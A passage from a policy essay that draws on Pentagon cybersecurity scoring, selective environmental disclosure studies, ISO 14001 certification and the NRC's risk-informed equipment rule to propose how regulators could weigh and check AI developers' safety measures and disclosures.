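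Some of the values are debatable. Scanning for vulnerabilities is worth 5 points, while fixing them in line with risk assessments is worth only 1, although a scan doesn't protect a system until someone acts on the results. The Pentagon could defend this by pointing to a separate requirement, worth 5 points, to correct system flaws promptly. But the two requirements overlap, so a contractor that is slow to fix flaws could lose 1 point or 6 depending on how the assessor reads them.

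The larger problem is that the score adds up points for each safeguard separately, although safeguards often depend on one another. DoD writes that failing to limit system access to authorised users makes all the other access-control requirements ineffective. Those 21 requirements are worth 49 points, so on that reasoning a contractor with only this gap should lose 54 points and score 56. It actually loses 5 and scores 105. The ban on postponing 5-point requirements corrects most of the error, because the contractor can't get even conditional status, but an official who looked only at the score would think the contractor's security was nearly perfect.

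Fixed weights also fit some contractors better than others. Encrypting mobile devices is worth only 3 points because the exposure is limited to the data on those devices. That makes sense for a company with a few work phones, but if engineers keep most of their drawings on tablets, leaving them unencrypted could expose nearly everything. The Pentagon adjusts the score for technology that a company doesn't allow, such as wireless access, but not for where the company keeps its data.

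Universities with defence contracts have asked for more flexibility (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). They may have a good case, since a campus works very differently from a factory. But if each contractor could adjust the weights, the scoring would be much easier to manipulate and scores would no longer be comparable. The Pentagon's compromise is to vary the requirements by the sensitivity of the information and keep the same weights for everyone within a level. At Level 3, the 24 extra requirements count equally, at 1 point each, and a contractor must have a perfect Level 2 score before it can start.

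In July 2026 the Pentagon asked contractors which of the 110 requirements meaningfully reduce risk. Jenner & Block infer that it may be considering a shorter list. The question is sensible, but contractors' answers may also reflect which requirements cost them the most.

### Whether the score predicts breaches

The Pentagon could test the weights by checking whether contractors with low scores suffer more breaches, and whether the gaps attackers exploit are the 5-point ones. It is well placed to do this because contractors must report both their scores and cyber incidents to it. It would need results for each requirement, since a total score doesn't identify the gaps.

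Even with good records, comparing the breaches reported by high-scoring and low-scoring contractors could mislead. Audit logs and network monitoring are worth 5 points each, and a company without them is less likely to notice an attack. Suppose that among 1,000 low-scoring contractors 30 suffer a breach and 10 notice it, while among 1,000 high-scoring ones 15 suffer a breach and 12 notice it. The high-scoring group would report more breaches despite suffering half as many. Attackers also prefer valuable targets, which may have better security than most. A fair test would compare contractors that do similar work, and would count breaches that outsiders such as the FBI discover as well as those that contractors report.

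### A similar table for AI safety measures

An AI regulator would first need a common list of requirements, because companies commit to different things in their frameworks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code is a reasonable place to start. The regulator could then sort the items by what might happen if a company left each one out, and publish its reasons. It should collect a result for each item instead of a total, and name the items that companies can't postpone.

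For some safeguards, AI developers could do better than expert judgement. A developer can switch off one filter in a test environment, send the model a set of dangerous requests and count how many succeed, whereas the Pentagon can't switch off a contractor's malware protection to see whether attackers get in. To find out which safeguards depend on each other, the developer would have to switch them off in combination. Ten safeguards have 1,024 possible combinations, but testing with all ten on, with each one off and with each pair off would take only 56 runs. Such tests would cover only the attacks that testers thought of. They would be little help in setting a value for incident reporting or a programme against insider threats, for which the regulator would need records of real incidents.

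The point values would also have to depend on what the model can do. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons matters very little if the model can provide no more than a textbook does, but a great deal if it can guide a novice through the work. The regulator could set levels, as CMMC does, but base them on a model's abilities instead of the sensitivity of a contractor's information. Each level would need its own table of values, and the regulator would have to revise these tables much more often than the Pentagon has revised its own.

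The hardest items would be those that nobody yet knows how to meet. The Pentagon can refuse to let a contractor postpone malware protection because any contractor can buy it, but reliable measures against loss of control are still a research problem. A regulator that refused to let developers postpone these measures would in effect ban the models that need them. It might decide that a ban is right for the most capable models. Otherwise it would have to allow postponement, specify what a developer must do in the meantime, such as keeping the model in a closely monitored test environment, and set a date for reviewing that decision.

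## Environmental reports that leave out the most harmful items

The Pentagon had to rely on expert judgement for its point values. Pollution researchers can sometimes do better by estimating how many tons of each pollutant a company releases and what each ton costs society. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou used such estimates in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016) to test whether companies left their most harmful pollutants out of their environmental reports. The average company didn't, and the most damaging companies were the least selective. But some companies published figures for many minor pollutants and none for the serious ones.

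### How the study priced pollution

The sample covered, from 2004 to 2007, 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries. More than half were based in the US, the UK or Japan. The companies ranged from mines and chemical makers to banks and hotels.

The data came from Trucost, a firm that sells estimates of companies' environmental impact. As Marquis and colleagues describe it, Trucost worked in five steps:

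1. It divided each company's revenue among 464 industries.
2. It used national pollution registries, such as the US Toxic Release Inventory, to determine which pollutants and natural resources were relevant to those industries. It tracked more than 700 in all.
3. It estimated how much of each one an industry releases or uses per dollar of output, and multiplied that by the company's revenue.
4. It multiplied each quantity by a damage cost from academic research. For greenhouse gases, the cost was $31 a ton.
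5. It searched the company's reports and website for published figures, and counted only those that covered worldwide operations. A company that admitted releasing arsenic but didn't say how much got no credit.

Trucost didn't need a company's environmental report for the first four steps, so the company couldn't shorten its list of relevant pollutants by omitting some from the report.

Because the estimates use industry averages, they don't distinguish a factory with excellent filters from a heavily polluting competitor with the same revenue in the same industry. A "damaging" company in this study is therefore one in a damaging industry, and it may run its own plants well.

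### The selective-disclosure score

The score is the difference between two shares. The first is ordinary coverage, applied to reporting, and the second is the same share weighted by damage cost:

Selective disclosure = (indicators disclosed ÷ indicators relevant) − (damage cost of those disclosed ÷ total damage cost)

Suppose a factory releases three pollutants. The price for greenhouse gases is Trucost's, and the other two are invented.

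| Pollutant | Tons | Damage per ton | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 10,000 | $31 | $310,000 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 100 | $900 | $90,000 |
| Arsenic | 2 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The total is $1 million. The factory's score depends on which figures it publishes:

| Figures published | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases and nitrogen oxides | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
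| Greenhouse gases and arsenic | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.24 |
| Arsenic only | 0.33 | 0.60 | −0.27 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive score means that the missing pollutants do more damage, on average, than the published ones. The score can approach 1 in extreme cases. A company that publishes figures for 99 of 100 pollutants scores 0.98 if the missing one does 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others.

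The last two rows of the table show a weakness in the score: a company that publishes nothing scores the same as one that publishes everything, because neither gives a misleading picture of what it has left out. Readers also need the share of damage to know how much is missing. In an earlier draft of the study, Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the companies that had published nothing and got nearly identical results.

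### Which companies hid their worst pollutants

The average score in the draft was −0.10, so the typical company was somewhat more likely to report its serious pollutants than its minor ones. Scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The company with the highest score, 0.63, left out at least 63% of its estimated damage.

One might expect damaging companies to hide more, since they have more to hide. Marquis and Toffel found the opposite. These are the main effects from the draft, after allowing for industry, size and other differences:

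| Difference between companies | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage one standard deviation higher | −0.101 |
| Headquarters in a country one standard deviation more globalised | −0.105 |
| Shares listed on a foreign stock exchange | −0.027 |
| One standard deviation more environmental campaign groups per person | No clear effect |
| One standard deviation more civil liberties and political rights | No clear effect |

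The first two effects are substantial, each nearly half a standard deviation of the score. The effect of globalisation is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers handled missing data differently.

In a summary of the final article, *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) attribute the first effect to scrutiny. Regulators and campaigners watch heavy polluters closely, so these companies are more likely to be caught if they publish a flattering selection.

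Campaign groups and civil liberties made a small difference for the most damaging companies. A company with damage one standard deviation higher scored 0.103 lower in a country with an average number of campaign groups, and 0.119 lower in a country with one standard deviation more groups. The corresponding figure for civil liberties was 0.115. Press freedom, strict accounting standards and binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, had no clear effect.

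Scrutiny may not be the whole explanation. Greenhouse gases do most of the environmental damage in steel and cement, so a company in these industries that reports only its carbon emissions gets a strongly negative score. It may have reported them because investors everywhere were asking about carbon, rather than because local campaigners were watching. The researchers compared companies within broad industries, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. They also couldn't observe motives, and acknowledge that some companies may have left items out by accident.

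Marquis and Toffel suggest that reporting programmes could require outside checks but exempt companies listed on a strict foreign exchange. This exemption seems too generous, because the effect of a foreign listing is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so many of these companies must still report selectively.

### Certified plants that barely use the standard

A company can also adopt a standard on paper and ignore it in practice. Researchers have studied this for ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation manages its work but doesn't require a particular level of performance, so a certified plant doesn't have to pollute less than an uncertified one.

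For *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler (2008) sent a questionnaire to 3,196 American certificate holders in 2005 and 2006, and about 13% replied. Around 40% of the responding plants said they had built the standard into their daily operations to a large or very large extent, while almost 11% said they had made little or no effort to do so. The plants' own environmental managers answered the questionnaire and had reason to present the standard as a success, so the true share of plants that made little or no effort may well be higher.

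Plants that used the standard daily also reported more improvement in areas such as waste, fines and accidents. Yin and Schmeidler scored both daily use and improvement from 1 to 5. A plant that scored one point higher for daily use reported about 0.2 points more improvement, after allowing for its size, its industry and the age of its certificate. Setting clear performance goals and tracking them was associated with about 0.3 points more improvement. A plant can get a certificate without doing either.

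These results are based on managers' opinions of their own plants, and an optimistic manager might rate everything highly. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of a serious problem. They had also hoped to use official pollution data, but most respondents skipped the question needed to match each plant to its records.

In 2011, Aravind and Christmann compared certified and uncertified plants more directly. Overall, the two groups' environmental performance didn't differ significantly. Only the certified plants that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified plants. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes those that implemented it poorly as firms that hadn't put much time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. Such a plant can tidy up its documents for the auditor and then neglect the system until the next visit.

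This may help explain why earlier studies of ISO 14001 had conflicting results. If 40% of certified plants cut their pollution by 10% and the rest don't cut it at all, the average cut is only 4%, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

*Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) found that certified firms in China adjusted how far they complied according to how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. An AI regulator could likewise ask holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for dated records from the months between audits, which would show whether a company updated its risk assessments only in the week before each audit.

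### Why silence should be bad news

One argument in economics is that companies will disclose everything even without a regulator. Suppose four companies have caused damage of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million, and each knows only its own figure. Customers assume that a silent company has caused the average damage for all the silent companies.

If all four stay silent, customers assume $2.5 million for each. The two cleanest companies therefore publish their figures to improve their reputations. The average for the remaining two is $3.5 million, so the $3 million company has a reason to publish as well. Customers can then work out that the only silent company is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

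Full disclosure depends on three conditions: customers know that the company has the information, publishing it costs nothing, and customers notice when it is missing. A simple model shows how many companies can stay silent when one of these conditions fails. Suppose that a large number of companies cause harm at levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that every company above some level t stays silent. The average harm among the silent companies is then (1 + t)/2.

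If publishing costs c, on the same scale as harm, a company at level t is equally well off either way when

t + c = (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c.

With a cost of 0.1, t is 0.8, and the worst 20% of companies stay silent.

Suppose publishing is free, but only a fraction a of the audience considers why a company is silent, while the rest assume a silent company is average. The level becomes t = 1/(2 − a). If a is 1/2, t is 2/3 and the worst third of companies stay silent.

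In this example, disclosure suffers most when companies haven't measured their harm. If half of the companies never measured it, and customers can't tell which ones, a company with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result. Setting t equal to the average harm among all silent companies gives t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The worst 41% of the companies that did measure their harm can then stay silent. These figures depend on harm being evenly spread, but with other spreads the worst companies still stay silent.

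Environmental reports often fail the attention condition. In an example from Marquis and Toffel, a railway company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, and the other five account for 49% of the damage. Few readers would know that 27 pollutants were relevant, let alone which five were missing.

Companies may also keep quiet about things that reflect well on them. *Substantive Implementation with Symbolic Silence* found that corporations with a prominent environmental certification were less likely to publicise it when their recent conduct contradicted it, apparently because they feared looking like hypocrites. A company's silence therefore doesn't prove that it has no certificate.

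### What carries over to AI

AI regulators would benefit most from drawing up the list of expected disclosures themselves, without asking the company. Trucost used a company's line of business to work out which pollutants to expect. A regulator could similarly work out which test results a developer should be expected to disclose, based on what its model can do and what developers of similar models have tested. Trucost had an advantage, though, because governments already required many plants to report their pollution to public registries. California's incident reporting rules are a start toward similar requirements for AI, but they cover only severe cases.

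Damage prices are much harder to transfer to AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, and companies emit it every year, so researchers can count the tons and debate the price. Most severe AI risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, have no comparable record for estimating how often the harm will occur or how bad it will be.

Suppose a developer publishes nine of ten test results, and each published result covers a risk with expected damage of $10 million a year. The missing result covers a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000 per year, its expected annual damage is $100 million and the developer's selective-disclosure score is 0.43. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected damage is $1 million and the score is −0.09. Experts could easily disagree that much about the chance, so the same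 omission might look very serious or trivial.

A regulator can sometimes detect a misleading selection without prices, because the score is positive whenever the missing items are worse on average than the published ones. If a developer publishes its tests for rude language and wrong answers but leaves out the one for biological weapons, ranking the tests by the severity of the harms they cover is enough. The regulator needs prices only to measure how misleading the selection is. Some AI harms, such as losses from fraud or the cost of repairing hacked systems, are closer to pollution, and the regulator could collect real figures for them.

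Scrutiny may be less effective in AI than it was for polluters. Campaigners can take samples from a river below a factory, but a developer's internal test results stay on its own computers. Large developers get more attention than small ones, which may push them to publish more, but outsiders have fewer ways to catch omissions than they have with polluters.

A company's silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result in AI, because outsiders often don't know whether a test took place, as with xAI's Grok 4. A regulator can make silence more informative by requiring the tests, because a company with a bad result could then no longer pretend it hadn't run them. It can also make publishing easier by providing a standard form, and draw attention to gaps by naming the companies that haven't filed one.

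Dangerous results would remain a problem even then. The drawbacks of publishing them are greatest when a model is most dangerous, so a regulator would have to see them in confidence.

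## Nuclear plants that may drop requirements on low-risk equipment

Nuclear meltdowns, like the worst accidents AI could cause, are too rare for past damage to show how much each safeguard matters. US nuclear plants instead use models of how accidents could happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.69, published in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), lets a plant use its model to drop special quality and testing requirements for equipment that matters little to safety.

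The rule allows partial adoption, but a plant must first show that dropping a requirement adds little risk. An AI regulator could copy much of the procedure, but the failure rates that go into the risk model would be much harder to get.

### Why plants wanted to drop requirements

US regulators originally decided which equipment needed special treatment by drawing up a fixed set of accidents that every plant must withstand. Equipment needed in those accidents is "safety-related" and gets special treatment. The NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* defines special treatment as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice. These requirements include extra testing, paperwork and quality checks.

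Regulators chose those accidents before they had data from operating plants. By 2005, US plants had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years, according to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), the manual for the rule written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. Each plant had also built a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that uses failure data to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. These models showed that some equipment classified as safety-related hardly mattered to safety and that some important equipment had been left off the list.

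The rule therefore sorts equipment into four classes:

| | Matters to safety | Matters little to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Class 1: special treatment stays | Class 3: the plant may drop most special treatment |
| Not safety-related | Class 2: the plant must check that its treatment is good enough, monitor performance and report failures | Class 4: no treatment requirements under the rule |

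A plant that uses the rule to save money on class 3 equipment also takes on duties for class 2 equipment, which it may have neglected. The plant still keeps its class 3 equipment. It must test and repair a class 3 pump, for example, and have reasonable confidence that the pump would work in an earthquake.

### How a plant gets permission

A plant first applies to change its licence. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, requires the plant to describe how it will sort its equipment, show that its risk model is good enough for that sorting, and submit the results of a peer review of the model against NRC-endorsed criteria.

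The NRC approves the method but not each decision the plant makes with it. This saves the agency a great deal of work, but it must trust the plant to apply the method properly. As safeguards, the plant must write down its reasons for classifying an item before it drops any requirement, and inspectors can visit later. They follow the NRC's inspection procedure, *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021), to verify that the plant's programmes match what the agency approved.

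The plant chooses which systems to sort and can start with those with the largest expected savings, but it must sort each system in full. If a cooling system has 40 valves, the plant can't assess only the ten it would like to downgrade. The Nuclear Energy Institute explains that a part may serve several functions, which engineers might miss if they looked at it alone. The requirement also makes cherry-picking harder, since the engineers have to classify the other 30 valves as well.

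The model must at least cover severe accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power. For fires, earthquakes, storms and shutdowns, a plant without a full model may use a cruder screening method, but then every item the screening relies on counts as significant. Suppose a wall protects a pump from tornado debris. A plant without a tornado model has to treat the wall as significant, even though a model might show that tornadoes are so rare at the site that the wall hardly matters.

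The less a plant knows about a risk, the fewer requirements it can drop. Cohere did the reverse in its AI safety framework, citing immature research as a reason to exclude certain risks.

### Two importance measures

Engineers use two numbers to decide whether an item matters. Risk achievement worth (RAW) measures how much worse things would be without it:

RAW = total risk with the item absent ÷ present total risk

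Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) is the share of present risk that runs through the item's failure:

F-V = risk from accidents in which the item fails ÷ present total risk

A very reliable valve can have a high RAW and a low F-V. Losing it would greatly increase the plant's risk, but it fails so rarely that it contributes little to the present risk. An unreliable valve with several backups may have a low RAW and a higher F-V.

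An item counts as potentially significant, and the plant protects it, if losing it would more than double the risk (RAW above 2) or if more than half a percent of the risk involves its failure (F-V above 0.005). For a common-cause failure, in which one problem disables several items together, the RAW cut-off is 20. The Nuclear Energy Institute took these cut-offs from similar applications that regulators had already accepted, so they are conventions rather than calculations of how much risk people should bear.

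The guideline works through the example of a valve, A, that operates alongside two others, B and C:

| Measure | Valve A | Cut-off | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-V, summed over all the ways it can fail | 0.0108 | 0.005 | Yes |
| RAW for valve A alone | 1.7 | 2 | No |
| RAW for A, B and C all failing to open | 54 | 20 | Yes |

Valve A looks unimportant if engineers imagine removing only that valve, because valves B and C can do its job. But if all three fail together, the risk is 54 times as high, so all three count as significant.

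The plant also repeats the calculation with higher and lower figures for human error and common-cause failures. This shows whether an item looks unimportant only because of a doubtful assumption.

### Testing the exemptions together

Items that each add little risk may add a lot as a group, so the plant runs two further checks. In the first, engineers assume that a class 3 item and any identical class 3 items in the system have all failed, and confirm that other equipment would still perform the key safety functions. In the second, they multiply the failure rates of all the low-significance items in the model by the same factor, for example 3 to 5, and recalculate the total risk. If the risk rises too much, the plant may have to lower the F-V cut-off, perhaps to 0.0025, and sort the equipment again.

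According to the record of an NRC meeting, the agency's advisory committee found the justification for setting this factor at five in an earlier draft weak, and recommended analysing uncertainty where possible. The 2005 guideline has two conditions for choosing the factor. The resulting risk must stay within the NRC's limits, and the plant must be able to detect a change of that size when it monitors the equipment. The first condition is rather circular, since a plant could meet it by picking a smaller factor. The second is much more useful, because staff should notice a decline before failures become as common as the test assumed.

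A panel then reviews the results. Its members must together have expertise in plant operation, design, systems engineering, safety analysis and risk modelling. The panel can move an item into a more protected class, but it can't downgrade one that was significant in the main risk model or the first of those checks. If members think the engineers misunderstood such an item, they can only send it back for another evaluation. They have more discretion when the item was significant only in something like a fire model or one of the repeated calculations.

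This restriction matters because the panel members work at the plant, and their employer saves money on every downgrade. AI companies could place the same restriction on their own safety committees, allowing them to add safeguards beyond those required by the test results but not to waive any of the required ones.

The plant has to review its classifications at least once every two refuelling outages. It also compares the actual failure rates of class 3 equipment with the rates it assumed, and adjusts its treatment or classification if necessary. Reversing an exemption can be awkward. Wysor, in slides on how the operator Southern Nuclear buys parts, asks what to do when an item returns to class 1, since the plant may have installed a cheaper part by then.

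### What happened at the plants

Southern Nuclear's Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to use the rule, ten years after the NRC issued it. Staff had spent more than two years on training and preparation, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2014), the trade group's blog. Since 2014, operators have applied on behalf of 73 reactor units, and the NRC reports that it has approved 67 of these applications.

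Plants can downgrade 75% of their safety-related items, according to *Delivering the Nuclear Promise*, a page on the rule by the engineering firm Structural Integrity Associates. Mirion (2025), a supplier of radiation equipment, says utilities reported saving $150,000 on each containment spray pump motor, $900,000 on each control-room chiller and $9 million on each radiation monitoring system by buying ordinary parts. Both firms sell to nuclear plants and have an interest in promoting the rule, but the savings are plausible because special treatment adds paperwork and testing to every purchase.

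Failure rates for class 3 equipment before and after the change would be far better evidence of whether the plants are as safe as before than the savings or the absence of meltdowns, and the rule requires plants to keep testing that equipment. Meltdowns are too rare to reveal even a doubling of the risk. Suppose each of 67 reactors would damage its core once in 100,000 years, a rate that the Nuclear Energy Institute uses as an example. Together they would average about 0.007 such accidents in ten years, and doubling the risk would raise that to about 0.013.

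The models are also weaker on pipes and tanks than on pumps. An NRC evaluation covers a method that the industry's research institute, EPRI, proposed in 2023 for sorting parts that hold pressure. The NRC wants to use risk models more widely. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let plants use them to show that a change is too minor to need the agency's prior approval. The proposal would also offer some applicants a quality-assurance system graded by risk. The NRC was aiming to have a final version ready for its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

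### Three AI safeguards, with invented numbers

The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards. Suppose a developer faces two dangers. Once a year, someone tries to misuse its model to cause serious harm, and succeeds only if filters and monitoring both miss the attempt. Each misses 10% of attempts, independently of the other. Once every two years, thieves try to steal the model, and security fails to stop 2% of attempts. These numbers are invented, and the example treats every incident as equally harmful.

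Misuse then causes 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 incidents a year, and theft causes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The total is 0.02, or one incident every 50 years.

| Safeguards dropped | Coverage | Incidents a year | Risk compared with present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Filters | 67% | 0.11 | 5.5 times |
| Monitoring | 67% | 0.11 | 5.5 times |
| Security | 67% | 0.51 | 25.5 times |
| Filters and security | 33% | 0.60 | 30 times |
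| Filters and monitoring | 33% | 1.01 | 50.5 times |

The last column shows each safeguard's risk achievement worth (RAW), which is the factor by which risk rises without it. Dropping any one safeguard leaves coverage at 67%, but dropping security raises the risk far more than dropping any other, because no other safeguard stops a thief.

F-V gives all three safeguards the same score, 50%, because half of the present risk requires both the filters and monitoring to fail, and the other half requires security to fail. A company deciding which safeguard to improve can use F-V to see that all three offer the same potential gain, but a regulator deciding how bad an omission is needs RAW.

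The two bottom rows have the same coverage but differ in whether the dropped safeguards protect against the same danger. Dropping only the filters adds 0.09 incidents a year, and dropping only security adds 0.49. Dropping both adds 0.58, the sum of the two, because they protect against different dangers. Filters and monitoring protect against the same danger. Dropping either one alone adds 0.09, but dropping both adds 0.99, more than five times the sum of 0.18.

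Fixed weights like the Pentagon's would therefore work for filters and security but not for filters and monitoring. A regulator can avoid this error without testing every combination by starting with groups of safeguards against the same danger, as nuclear engineers do with valves A, B and C.

The test with higher failure rates is also useful here, since a company is more likely to let a safeguard decline than to switch it off. If budget cuts triple the failure rate of the filters alone, the total doubles to 0.04 incidents a year. If they triple the rates for both filters and monitoring, the total rises to 0.10, five times the original. A regulator that approved each cut separately would expect only 0.06.

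### Where AI differs from a reactor

Nuclear engineers estimate failure rates from thousands of reactor-years of experience with pumps and valves. The developer in the example would have one successful theft in a hundred years, so it couldn't learn from experience whether its security fails 2% or 6% of the time. A filter's failure rate is easier to measure. If 100 of 1,000 dangerous test requests get through, the margin of error is about two percentage points, though that margin doesn't account for attacks the testers missed.

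Unlike earthquakes, attackers also react to what a company leaves out. The RAW for security is calculated as if thieves would keep trying once every two years after the company drops security. If they learned that the model was unprotected and tried five times a year, there would be about five thefts a year, and the risk would be 250 times the present level instead of 25.5. If good security scares thieves away, the company will record few attempts and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need much security.

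Safeguards may also fail for the same reason. An attacker might get past both the filters and the monitoring by disguising a request for help with a weapon as a harmless chemistry question, especially if the developer built both on the same language model. If each still fails 10% of the time but half of those failures happen together, both miss the same 5% of attempts instead of 1%, and the total risk triples from 0.02 to 0.06.

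This moves the two importance measures in opposite directions. Without filters the total would still be 0.11, so their RAW falls from 5.5 to 1.8, just below the nuclear cut-off. The filters look less important by this measure because they add less protection than the company believed. Their F-V rises from 50% to 83%, so they still count as significant, which is a good reason to use both measures.

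The nuclear guideline mostly covers common causes of failure within a single system, on the grounds that different systems have different designs and working conditions. An AI developer whose safeguards all depend on one model can't assume they differ in this way. It would have to attack the safeguards in combination to find out how often they fail together.

### Whether a ranking survives uncertainty

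AI companies publish hardly any numbers that could go into such a model. But OpenAI makes internal estimates for three of the four risks in its newer framework, so a regulator could ask for those estimates and the ranges around them.

Wide ranges would affect some conclusions more than others. In the invented example, security ranks above filters because dropping security adds 0.49 incidents a year, while dropping filters adds 0.09. The order reverses if misuse attempts are more than about 5.4 times as common as assumed and theft attempts stay the same. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each attempt rate is within a factor of ten of its estimate, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There is then about a one in five chance that filters matter more than security, so a company that dropped its filters because of this ranking would be taking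 a large risk.

Sorting safeguards into significant and insignificant ones is more robust than ranking them. In an extreme case, misuse attempts are ten times rarer than assumed and theft attempts ten times more common. The filters' RAW then falls to 1.09, well below the cut-off of 2, but their F-V is still about 1%, twice its cut-off. If the errors go the other way, security has a RAW of about 1.5 and an F-V of about 1%. All three safeguards stay in the protected class in both cases, although their order changes.

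The interaction between filters and monitoring also holds if the attempt rates are wrong. Dropping both adds 5.5 times as many incidents as the two separate effects combined, whether attackers try once a year or a hundred times. But some errors in the failure rates would change the result. If the two safeguards always failed together, dropping one would add no incidents as long as the other remained.

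A regulator could therefore use a rough model to decide which safeguards a company may not drop and which ones it should test together, without relying on an exact ranking. As in the nuclear rule, the regulator could also treat a safeguard as significant if the company can't estimate how often it fails, until the company has better evidence.

Both importance measures are seriously flawed for this purpose because they compare each safeguard with the company's present risk. Suppose a careless developer has the same three safeguards but ignores a third danger that causes three incidents a year. Its total risk is 3.02 incidents a year. Dropping the filters raises this to 3.11, which gives them a RAW of 1.03, and their F-V is only 0.3%. Monitoring has the same scores, and security has a RAW of 1.16 and an F-V of 0.3%. All three safeguards now fall below both cut-offs, so the careless developer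 could treat them as unimportant, while a careful competitor would have to keep them all.

The nuclear guideline reduces this problem by assessing fires, earthquakes and other hazards separately before combining them, so that one large risk can't hide the rest. The NRC also limits how much total risk may rise. AI companies have mostly not stated how much risk they would accept, so a regulator using these measures would have to set that limit itself.
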